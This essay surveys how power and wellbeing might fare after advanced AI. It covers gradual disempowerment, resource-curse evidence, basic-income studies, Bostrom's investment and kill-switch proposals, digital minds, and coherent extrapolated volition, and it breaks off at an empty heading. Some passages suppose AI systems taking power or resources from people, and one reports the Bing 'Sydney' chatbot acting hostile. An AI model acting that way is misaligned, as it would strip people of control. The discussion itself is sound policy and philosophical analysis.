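Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a coup or takeover, even if every AI system does what its users ask. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and boycott, but mostly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a modern society without it. If AI does most of the work, people lose the influence that came with doing it.

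Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. Employers must also pay minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety costs for human workers, but few such costs for AI. The expectation that AI will take over a job speeds up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon read medical scans has less reason to spend ten years training as a radiologist. Hospitals then find fewer radiologists to hire, so they buy the AI sooner.

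Today, the state needs people to pay taxes, staff its police and army, and write and apply its laws. A police officer can ignore a cruel order, and a judge can interpret a harsh law leniently. Automated police and judges might do neither. If AI also drafts the laws, they could become so complicated that citizens need another AI to explain them. Elections might continue while politicians mostly approve what their AI systems propose.

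Ideas have also needed people to survive. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes called itself "Sydney" and acted emotional and occasionally hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people spread the Sydney conversations because they found them interesting, so this is only weak evidence that a culture could survive without people.

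Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make more elaborate art and reach larger audiences than before, yet have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a family's income doubles from $20,000 to $40,000, while the cost of the land and energy it uses rises tenfold, from $6,000 to $60,000. The family can no longer afford them, even if films, medical advice and conversation have become free.

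Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, could move the problem instead of solving it, because people would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. They also expect AI companies to spend some of their profits on keeping the rules favourable, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public opinion. They suggest tracking the loss of human influence, for instance by measuring the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

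The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI might likewise strike, vote for bans or wreck data centres long before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity". He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

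This is a strong objection to the view that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider attempts to resist and explain why they might fail. Resistance also has to happen while people's work still matters. A strike at that point can bring down a government, but the same strike ten years later might pass almost unnoticed. And a violent struggle over AI could end with one side taking emergency powers, which would make a coup more likely.

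### Governments that live on machine income

Some writers fear an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse said to afflict oil-rich countries. In this scenario, rulers stay in power but lose their reasons to look after anyone else. A government funded by taxes on workers benefits when they are healthy and well educated. If it can rely on taxes from AI companies instead, schools and hospitals no longer add to its revenue. The government then stops paying for them, and a poorer, less educated public finds it harder to object.

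The public would also lose a means of protest. Suppose ordinary people supply 60% of a government's revenue. If half of them refuse to pay, the government loses 30% of its revenue and probably has to negotiate. If they supply only 4%, the same protest costs it 2%. Most rich countries are far from relying so little on ordinary people's taxes. In 2022, taxes on all kinds of companies made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

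Hundreds of studies have examined whether natural resources have such effects. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries. No country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. The evidence that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic is stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

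Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this research. Bad government may cause dependence on oil, rather than result from it, by keeping other industries from developing. Countries with oil may also differ from others in lasting ways that affect their politics. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse.

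*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s there was little sign of a curse, but countries also produced little oil. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach rulers. After 1980, countries producing at least $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at less than half the rate of other countries, and those producing at least $500 worth did so at a fifth of the rate.

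Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo counted 45 of 53 resource-rich countries as unharmed or even helped. Haber and Menaldo did so because most of these countries had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had become more democratic too, and by a larger amount. The objection seems right, because a country that slowly became more democratic with oil might have done so faster without it. Ross was defending a result he had first published in 2001, but he and Andersen used their critics' own data and statistical model, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

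Scholars still disagree about the resource curse and, as Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, do not even agree on what it means. Some mean that oil makes countries less democratic, others that it preserves existing autocracies, and others that it stabilises governments of any kind. Researchers also disagree about how oil produces its effects. Rulers may use the money to keep taxes low, so that fewer people demand a say, or to buy supporters. If buying supporters is the right explanation, cutting people out of the tax system matters less than the intelligence curse argument implies.

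If wealth from AI affects politics as oil wealth has, it would make it harder for people in autocracies such as Saudi Arabia to win power, but it would not take power from people who already have it, as in Norway. Norway was an established democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it remains one. But even the richest oil state needs people to patrol its streets and run its ministries, and a government with enough capable machines might not. This could make AI much more dangerous to democracy than oil.

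The history also suggests that it matters who receives the money. Oil seems to have harmed democracy once governments, rather than foreign companies, took most of the profits. This complicates proposals to send machine income through the state, because a state with an AI fund would be more like an oil state than a state without one. But if the companies keep the money, they could use it to buy political influence. If many companies compete to sell similar AI, though, prices may fall so far that nobody makes profits as large as those from oil.

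Autocrats have used oil money very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109. Fear of revolt seems to have pushed Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies into building welfare states. If automated police made revolt hopeless, whether a country came to resemble Oman or Equatorial Guinea would depend much more on the ruler's character.

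### Whether payments can outlast bargaining power

Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho use this to question the belief that a basic income must collapse once its recipients have nothing to bargain with. They think it is not inherently impossible to pay unproductive people indefinitely. Each rich citizen keeps paying taxes because the others' taxes fund the courts that would make her pay if she cheated.

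There is also a case for worry. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities. Those workers could organise strikes, so elites had good reason to give them the vote. If elites stop needing such workers, democracy may eventually disappear, unless people have found another way to keep their power.

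Payments to the public could continue for years and then stop, as a small example shows. Suppose ten people own all the robots. Each gains 20 a year from trading with the other nine and pays 5 to the public, and they all refuse to trade with anyone who stops paying. An owner who stops alone saves 5 but loses 20, whereas if all ten agree to stop, each saves 5 and loses nothing. The threat of losing trade therefore keeps any one owner from stopping alone, but the public needs some power of its own to prevent all ten from stopping together.

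Pensioners have power of their own because they vote in large numbers. The workers who support them also have ageing parents and expect to retire one day. A robot owner would have no such reason to sympathise with people who own no robots, since she doesn't expect to lose hers. Pensions are therefore good evidence that payments to people who do no work can survive as long as the recipients' votes count, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if votes stopped counting. After full automation, nearly everyone would be a recipient, and their numbers would be a huge advantage in elections but of little help elsewhere.

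### Shares in the companies that build AI

In the model that Bostrom calls "open global investment", one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world, including America's rivals. The present situation is fairly close to this, so he is partly warning against moving away from it, above all by nationalising the companies. The host government would still regulate them and could stop them from releasing unsafe products, but it would promise not to seize them or impose special punitive taxes. Foreign governments and elites who owned shares would have something to lose from sabotage or an all-out race.

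Bostrom compares this with a project owned by the US government. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. By this measure, selling shares to everyone is slightly fairer. But the coefficient doesn't measure how much control comes with a stake. If their elections still worked, Americans could vote out a president who ran a national project badly, whereas a small shareholder can seldom remove anyone. People in poor countries would have very little influence under either plan, as Bostrom concedes, though he thinks they would have even less under a national project.

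Everything then depends on who has the votes. Bostrom suggests that a company could issue three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose that the founders own 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everybody else owns the ordinary kind. The founders' part of the vote is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 91\%$$

so nobody could remove them. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely distributed. Even with one vote per share, most people invest through funds that vote for them. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

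The promises to investors also limit what citizens can change later. If half of the country's income were going to one company, Congress might want to impose the sort of capital tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe, but it would have to break its promises to do so. Bostrom wants such promises to be hard to break, because investors won't trust them otherwise. Protecting owners this way conflicts with letting voters revise a decision, and his proposal mostly favors the owners.

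He also suggests a way for foreign countries to enforce the bargain. Each would hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut them down. Governments could use this veto if the United States tried to seize the company, but it would not let them decide what the AI should do. Their citizens would share in the veto only where they could influence their own government.

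Bostrom intends all this for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes that by then it will be clearer what sort of government the world needs, and that people will have very capable AI advisers to help them reform it.

### A joint project, a convention or something like today

Governments could instead build AGI together, as European governments built the particle physics laboratory CERN. Or they could copy Intelsat, an international organisation that set up a satellite network. In one of its two governing bodies, member states had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the network and used it, while in the other each had a single vote. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other members gained power over time. Member governments therefore had more power to change how Intelsat worked than most foreign shareholders have over an American company. Citizens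 had a say only through their governments, so people living under dictatorships had none.

Bostrom doubts that a joint AGI project could keep its secrets with staff from many countries, or move as fast as a private company. A joint project would not prevent rivals by itself, since countries could still build their own, as the Soviet Union did when it answered Intelsat with its own satellite network, Intersputnik. Countries would have to agree to give up their own projects, and it is hard to see why the leading two would do so now. Bostrom allows that if they were ever willing, they might prefer a joint project to an American company in which they could only buy shares.

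A convention would require less of governments. They would agree on rules, for example on who may command military AI or claim resources in space, and leave companies and countries to build the technology. There would be no officeholders to remove, so the question is how easily people could change the rules. Suppose that 190 countries each independently have a 99% chance of accepting a sensible amendment. If all of them must accept it, it has only about a 15% chance of passing. If two-thirds are enough, it almost certainly passes, but a large majority could also take away protections that a minority relies on. The drafters would be writing something close to a world constitution, possibly in a hurry, and a very strict amendment rule could lock in their mistakes.

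The remaining option is to keep power spread about as widely as it is now, among many countries, several AI companies and, in democracies, the voters. A major advantage is that people already know how to remove those in power. Voters replace governments, shareholders replace directors, and customers leave a bad company for a better one. Having several strong rivals would also make a coup harder. But today's spread of power rests partly on the need for human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it may not last if everyone leaves it alone. Competition between companies and countries also drives gradual disempowerment. Keeping power where it is could therefore require large changes, such as giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties AI as good as the government's.

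### The agreements of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor could make coups less likely if the audits include checking whose instructions the companies' models follow. But none of these measures would let outsiders remove a company's leaders or give the public a share of its income. The accord is also voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

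Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack. It doesn't commit either government to any division of wealth or power, and other countries are not part of the talks.

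On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. A president can normally dismiss the people he appoints to such posts, so the appointment adds little to the checks on the president.

### A ruler who shares everything

Imagine a kind woman who commands every powerful AI system in the world and whom nobody can remove. She divides all income equally. She publishes a bill of rights and obeys it, and every month she holds a referendum and does what the majority wants.

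Her subjects have wealth and legal rights, but they have no control in the sense used here. Although they seem to make the decisions, each decision stands only because she allows it, and they cannot revise the one that put her in charge. She is also a counterexample to the strongest form of the intelligence curse, because she looks after her people even though she doesn't need them.

Someone who cares only about how well people live may see nothing wrong with a kind dictator, for as long as she stays kind. Suppose that in each decade there is a 95% chance that she stays kind and sane. Her chance of doing so for a century is about 60%, and if she fails, her subjects can't correct it. Voters often choose badly too, but they usually get another chance within a few years. She might also come to rely on AI advisers whose advice she can't check, and could then lose control without noticing.

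Other people would object even if she were certain to stay kind. A slave whose master never beats him is still a slave, because he can live as he likes only with his master's permission. On this view the referendums make little difference, because consulting people does not remove her power over them.

If she agreed with this objection, she could meet it only by giving other people command of enough machines to remove her, not by being more generous. She might reasonably hesitate, because whoever took command next could be worse.

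## What a good life would be, and whose life counts

The kind ruler's subjects are rich, safe and equal, and no one needs them to work. Whether they live well depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have three main theories about this, which lead to different conclusions about a world without work.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and suffering count. On this view, work matters only for how it feels, and a society with excellent medicine and no drudgery could be close to perfect. Bostrom says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* that pleasure might be the most important single thing in such a future, and that people who look down on it might change their minds after experiencing it.

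Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Machines could satisfy most wants, but not the wish to be needed, or two billionaires' competing wishes to own the world's biggest yacht. They could also change what people want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying desires it helped to create. Defenders of the theory usually reply that only informed and unmanipulated desires count, but then somebody has to decide which desires qualify.

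On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, virtue, beauty and achievement. Most of these would survive in a world without work, but achievement looks doubtful if a machine could have done the same thing in a second. On one account, however, the value of achievement comes from meeting a difficult goal through an intricate plan, so winning a very hard game would count even though nobody needed the win.

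### The experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the best-known test of these theories in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to be a certain kind of person, to be in touch with reality, and to do things, not only feel as if we had done them.

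If it is reasonable to refuse a simulated life in the tank, pleasure can't be all that matters. Desire theories can explain the refusal, because a woman who wants to write a novel would only seem to write one in the tank. Objective list theories can explain it too, because they count friendship as part of a good life, and the friends in the tank are imaginary.

But people may refuse only because they dislike leaving the life they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. Roughly half said they would stay, which is hard to explain if people value contact with reality above all else. The thought experiment is still good evidence that many people care about more than how their lives feel.

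In a world without work, as in an experience machine, very little depends on what anyone does. That is troubling, even though the mountains and friends in a world without work are real.

### When effort has no practical point

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what they would then live for. He calls their condition "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort.

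Paid work would disappear first. According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this a fairly shallow problem. Bostrom's solution is a culture of leisure, in which schools would teach children to enjoy conversation, nature, art and games instead of preparing them for jobs.

The deeper problem is that many leisure activities also have a practical purpose, which technology could remove. A woman may jog for enjoyment and to keep fit, but if tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, only the enjoyment would be left. If AI could edit Italian into her brain, she would not need to study it. Even parents might be replaceable. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's suggestion that if a perfect machine substitute were available, parents might be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did the job themselves.

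Some of this is probably much further off than the end of paid work. Bostrom says in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that putting a skill directly into a brain would mean interpreting and changing perhaps trillions of connections without damaging what was already there. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do it. People could therefore live for a long time without jobs but still need effort to learn.

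Bostrom looks for what would remain, starting with what is easiest to secure. People could have intense pleasure, and they could take it in something worthwhile, such as great music or an elegant proof. They could also be active, with what Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". Golfers, for example, choose an arbitrary goal and forbid themselves the easy way of reaching it, carrying the ball to each hole. Such a purpose can matter a great deal to people. According to Kirkus Reviews, Bostrom observes that more people cheer a goal in football than the eradication of a disease.

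Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he imagines a computer that knows every weightlifter's genes and the ideal training programme, and can predict exactly how much each will lift in two years. The winner would be whoever never missed a session or, if athletes could buy new bodies, whoever paid most. Chess has survived computers that beat every human player, but those computers can't predict which of two human players will win. Alexander's objection applies better to contests of measurable strength than to games where chance and an opponent's choices matter.

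Artificial purposes may also feel fake, but Bostrom replies that other people can give us real ones. If a bride wants her brother to write a speech for her wedding, an AI can write a better speech but can't give her one written by him. A tradition may likewise die unless the people it belongs to keep it up themselves. Bostrom thinks many such reasons to act already exist, and that urgent problems make them hard to notice. In his more contrived example, one person arranges to be happier if a friend does a particular thing, so that the friend has a purpose. Alexander finds this sort of arrangement gimmicky, a fair criticism of this example but not of the wedding speech.

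Purposes that come from other people seem the most secure, but they depend on people continuing to want things from each other, which isn't guaranteed. Bostrom's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, has a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him, but would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. If AI companions became better company than nearly everyone, people could lose the reasons for acting that Bostrom relies on most.

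Life in Bostrom's utopia might also lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that meaning requires a person to produce something of value, which people there could hardly do. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds this alternative theory plausible, but complains that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals, or says how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the added pleasure would be worth the lost meaning.

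In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the exercise is parochial. He points out that Bostrom's book says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many past societies valued more than art appreciation. He expects future values to differ from ours at least as much as past ones did. This is a good reason not to design a utopia in detail around the tastes of present-day academics, but a weaker reason to ignore the loss of purpose, since a warrior whose machines fight better than he does would lose his too.

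Alexander's favourite idea in the book, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have zones where the machines would not rescue anyone. A climber there could die, so reaching the summit would take courage. But if she fell into a crevasse, she might change her mind and beg for help, and somebody would have had to decide beforehand whether to give it.

### Evidence from people who get money without working

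Sam Altman has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary, and this belief prompted one of the largest American trials of cash payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants lived in Illinois and Texas and had average household incomes of about $29,000, so the larger payment equalled roughly 40% of average household income.

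Most recipients kept working. When they enrolled, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 58% had jobs, compared with 59% of the control group. By the end, the figures were 72% and 74%, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Over the second and third years, recipients were about two percentage points less likely to be employed than the control group and worked roughly eight fewer days a year. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that other productive activities made up for the lost work. But parents reported supervising their children more closely, OpenResearch announced in 2025. Recipients reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but it fell back to the control group's level after that.

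By contrast, a Swedish study of larger and more lasting gains found that people who had won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared the winners of large prizes with similar players who had not won them. The effect showed no sign of fading, but it was small. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population past one or two people in every hundred. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still. Related research on Swedish winners found that they cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so most of them kept working too.

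How good this news is depends on the theory of wellbeing. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how their life is going, and it probably reflects whether they have what they want more than how they feel from day to day. The Swedish result should therefore count as weaker evidence of wellbeing for a hedonist than for a desire theorist.

Research on unemployment is much gloomier. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced their life satisfaction by far more than the lost income could explain. Much of this harm may come from shame rather than idleness. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. If shame is the reason, unemployment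 might hurt less in a society where nobody worked.

None of these studies shows what would happen in such a society. The American recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, so giving up a job would have been rash. The lottery winners lived among people who still worked, and most prizes were too small to retire on. Retired people have a career to look back on, and usually chose roughly when to leave it. In every case, other people's work kept shops, clubs and schools running. Ruan notes that work also gives people status, company and a timetable. An individual who stops working can still get some of these from people who continue.

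Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, may be the closest example of a whole community without work. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that about three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. People had far more time to read, but borrowing from the village library fell by about half. They were also very poor and hoped the factory would reopen, so Marienthal is a warning about poverty and lost hope as much as about free time.

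### Minds that may need less and gain more

Future societies may also include digital minds. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system is conscious, and Ruan does not count AI's welfare without credible evidence that it matters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious and consider what humans would owe it.

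"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" starts from Nozick's utility monster, which gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone else to it. The paper uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. It separately discusses the more disputed possibility of a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger.

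Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They could need far less energy than people. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds could also make better use of extra wealth. Unlike a human billionaire, a digital mind could buy more hardware to think faster and fit more experience into each year.

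The other ways depend on the theory of wellbeing:

- On hedonism, digital minds could have more pleasure than people do. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers need not copy that.
- On a simple desire theory, a mind that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars would be satisfied for ever.
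- On objective-list theories, digital minds could know more than any human, keep up more friendships, and pursue vast projects without getting tired.

The case of the fourteen stars seems a better argument against simple desire theories than for building such minds. But the possibility of super-beneficiaries does not depend on any one theory of wellbeing, so Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts that digital minds could have wellbeing.

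A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two possibilities: that one digital mind might gain more from a resource than one human, and that a large number of ordinary digital minds might collectively outweigh humanity. The objection is correct, and the difference matters to people who think that many small claims should not add up to override a large one. It matters less for income and votes, which societies usually distribute per individual.

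### The copying problem

Imagine that every person and every digital mind receives an equal share of a fund that pays out $R$ a year. If there are $H$ humans, and $N$ digital minds that double in number every month, each share after $t$ months is

$$\frac{R}{H + N \cdot 2^{t}}$$

A fund of $83 trillion a year, about 70% of present world output, pays each of 8.3 billion humans $10,000 at first. The table starts with 1,000 digital minds.

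| Months | Digital minds | Yearly payment to each | Human share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 4.1 million | $9,995 | 99.95% |
| 23 | 8.4 billion | $4,973 | 49.7% |
| 27 | 134 billion | $582 | 5.8% |
| 33 | 8.6 trillion | $10 | 0.1% |

After a year of monthly doubling, hardly anyone would notice a difference. Eleven months later, digital minds would outnumber humans, and ten months after that, a person's payment would not keep her alive for a week, though it might still be plenty for a digital mind. Computer hardware would also have to double every month, which is far faster than anyone can build it today, but slower copying would only delay the result. If the number of digital minds doubled every year instead, they would outnumber humans after 23 years.

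Paying according to need would not help humans much, because the same money would buy a year of life for a digital mind but perhaps only a day for a human. A government could pay humans more simply because they are human. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy, at least towards minds very similar to our own. States already favour their citizens over needier foreigners, but a digital mind that had worked in a country for years could reasonably claim to belong to it.

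They suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds could. If people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If people could clone themselves before an election, the law might make each person share one vote with all her clones. By this reasoning, similar rules for digital minds would not be discrimination.

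The deposit seems much fairer than the shared vote because it puts the burden on whoever decides to make a copy, rather than on the copy. By month 23, each digital mind in the table would have about one eight-millionth of a vote. If each had gone on to lead its own life, this would be almost the same as having no vote.

People could also decide not to create super-beneficiaries. Some philosophers hold that we should make people happy but need not create happy people, so never building a mind doesn't wrong it. Taken strictly, this view also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people reject the strict form. The view gives no guidance once the minds exist, because their happiness then counts too.

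Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the human share would equal the world's entire output today. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and most people would lose little because limited resources can satisfy their ordinary wishes. The compromise would be hard to maintain, since the digital minds could take the human share whenever they liked. Their makers could design them to want to keep the bargain, but many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, because it has no natural ones.

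### How one moral choice reverses a verdict

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the question of who counts into a single number. They measure total welfare as

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[U(C_Y) + \lambda V(X_A)\right]dt$$

Here $U(C_Y)$ is the benefit people get from what they consume, and $r$ is the rate at which later benefits are discounted. $X_A$ is unverified activity by AI agents that has drifted from what people wanted. It uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested, and $V(X_A)$ is its value, if any, to the AI. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that value counts. At 0, which the paper calls the "Parasite View", such activity is pure waste. At 1, the "Successor View", AI systems are humanity's heirs, and the resources they use are their inheritance.

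Suppose a government is choosing between strict and loose checks on AI. The yearly benefits of each policy are invented, and they stay the same for ever so that discounting affects both policies equally.

| Policy | Benefit to people | Benefit to AI | Total if $\lambda = 0$ | Total if $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checks | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Loose checks | 40 | 200 | 40 | 240 |

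The two policies are equally good when $100 + 10\lambda = 40 + 200\lambda$, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.32. Strict checks are better below that value, and loose checks are better above it. Both sides agree about every fact in the table, so more economic research could not settle the disagreement.

A government unsure whether AI welfare matters could treat $\lambda$ as the probability that it counts fully rather than not at all. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the government would choose strict checks. But if AI systems are super-beneficiaries and gain ten times as much as the table assumes, the tipping point falls to about 0.03, and loose checks would be better by a wide margin. Minds that might not feel anything could then have a claim on most of the world's resources, because so much would be at stake if they did.

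That is a reason to distrust the calculation as well as human selfishness. The formula counts what AI systems gain but doesn't account for how they gain it. Someone who thinks digital minds matter as much as people might still deny that those minds may take resources from people who never agreed. The formula also leaves out middle courses, such as building fewer minds and treating them well. Catalini and colleagues suggest that the choice of $\lambda$ might matter less if people used technology to improve their ability to understand and direct AI, but they concede that AI that shared our knowledge of the world might still not share our aims.

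A $\lambda$ that is too low may be easier to correct than one that is too high. People who kept control and later found that AI systems could suffer might start treating them better, though too late for the minds they had already deleted. People who gave up their resources and control, and then found that the systems felt nothing, would probably be unable to get either back.

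## Reflecting before deciding

People who can't tell whether an AI system suffers, or how much achievement adds to a pleasant life, may want to put off final decisions about the future until they understand such questions better. Three proposals would let them wait. Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Under the long reflection, people would think these questions through themselves, safely and over a very long time. Viatopia requires only that society be well placed to reach a near-best future.

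### An AI that predicts what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In harder cases, working out his volition takes more than correcting his factual mistakes. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it's because Steve is dangerous, when the real reason is that Fred hates him. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, then the person he wants to be would be horrified by the murder. An AI that could predict this would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

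The AI would make such predictions for everyone alive, including how people would influence each other as they matured, and would act where the results agreed. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Imagine an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the AI couldn't predict what people would come to want, it would leave their options open.

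Yudkowsky meant this arrangement to be temporary. The AI would find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different AI. If people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody should act on them, the AI would shut down. He thought this much safer than giving a superintelligence a list of moral principles, because whoever wrote the list would leave out most of what people care about, and nobody could correct it later.

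Nobody knows how to build such a system, and Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap the idea within a year. It is also unclear how anyone could check the result. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge from our time might veto something good because it looked shocking, just as most Americans of 1800, including many abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky also says that if someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, no politician should claim to be following that person's true wishes. He thinks an AI needs different precautions from a politician, but the public would find it just as hard to tell an AI's faithful prediction from a rigged one.

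### Centuries of thought

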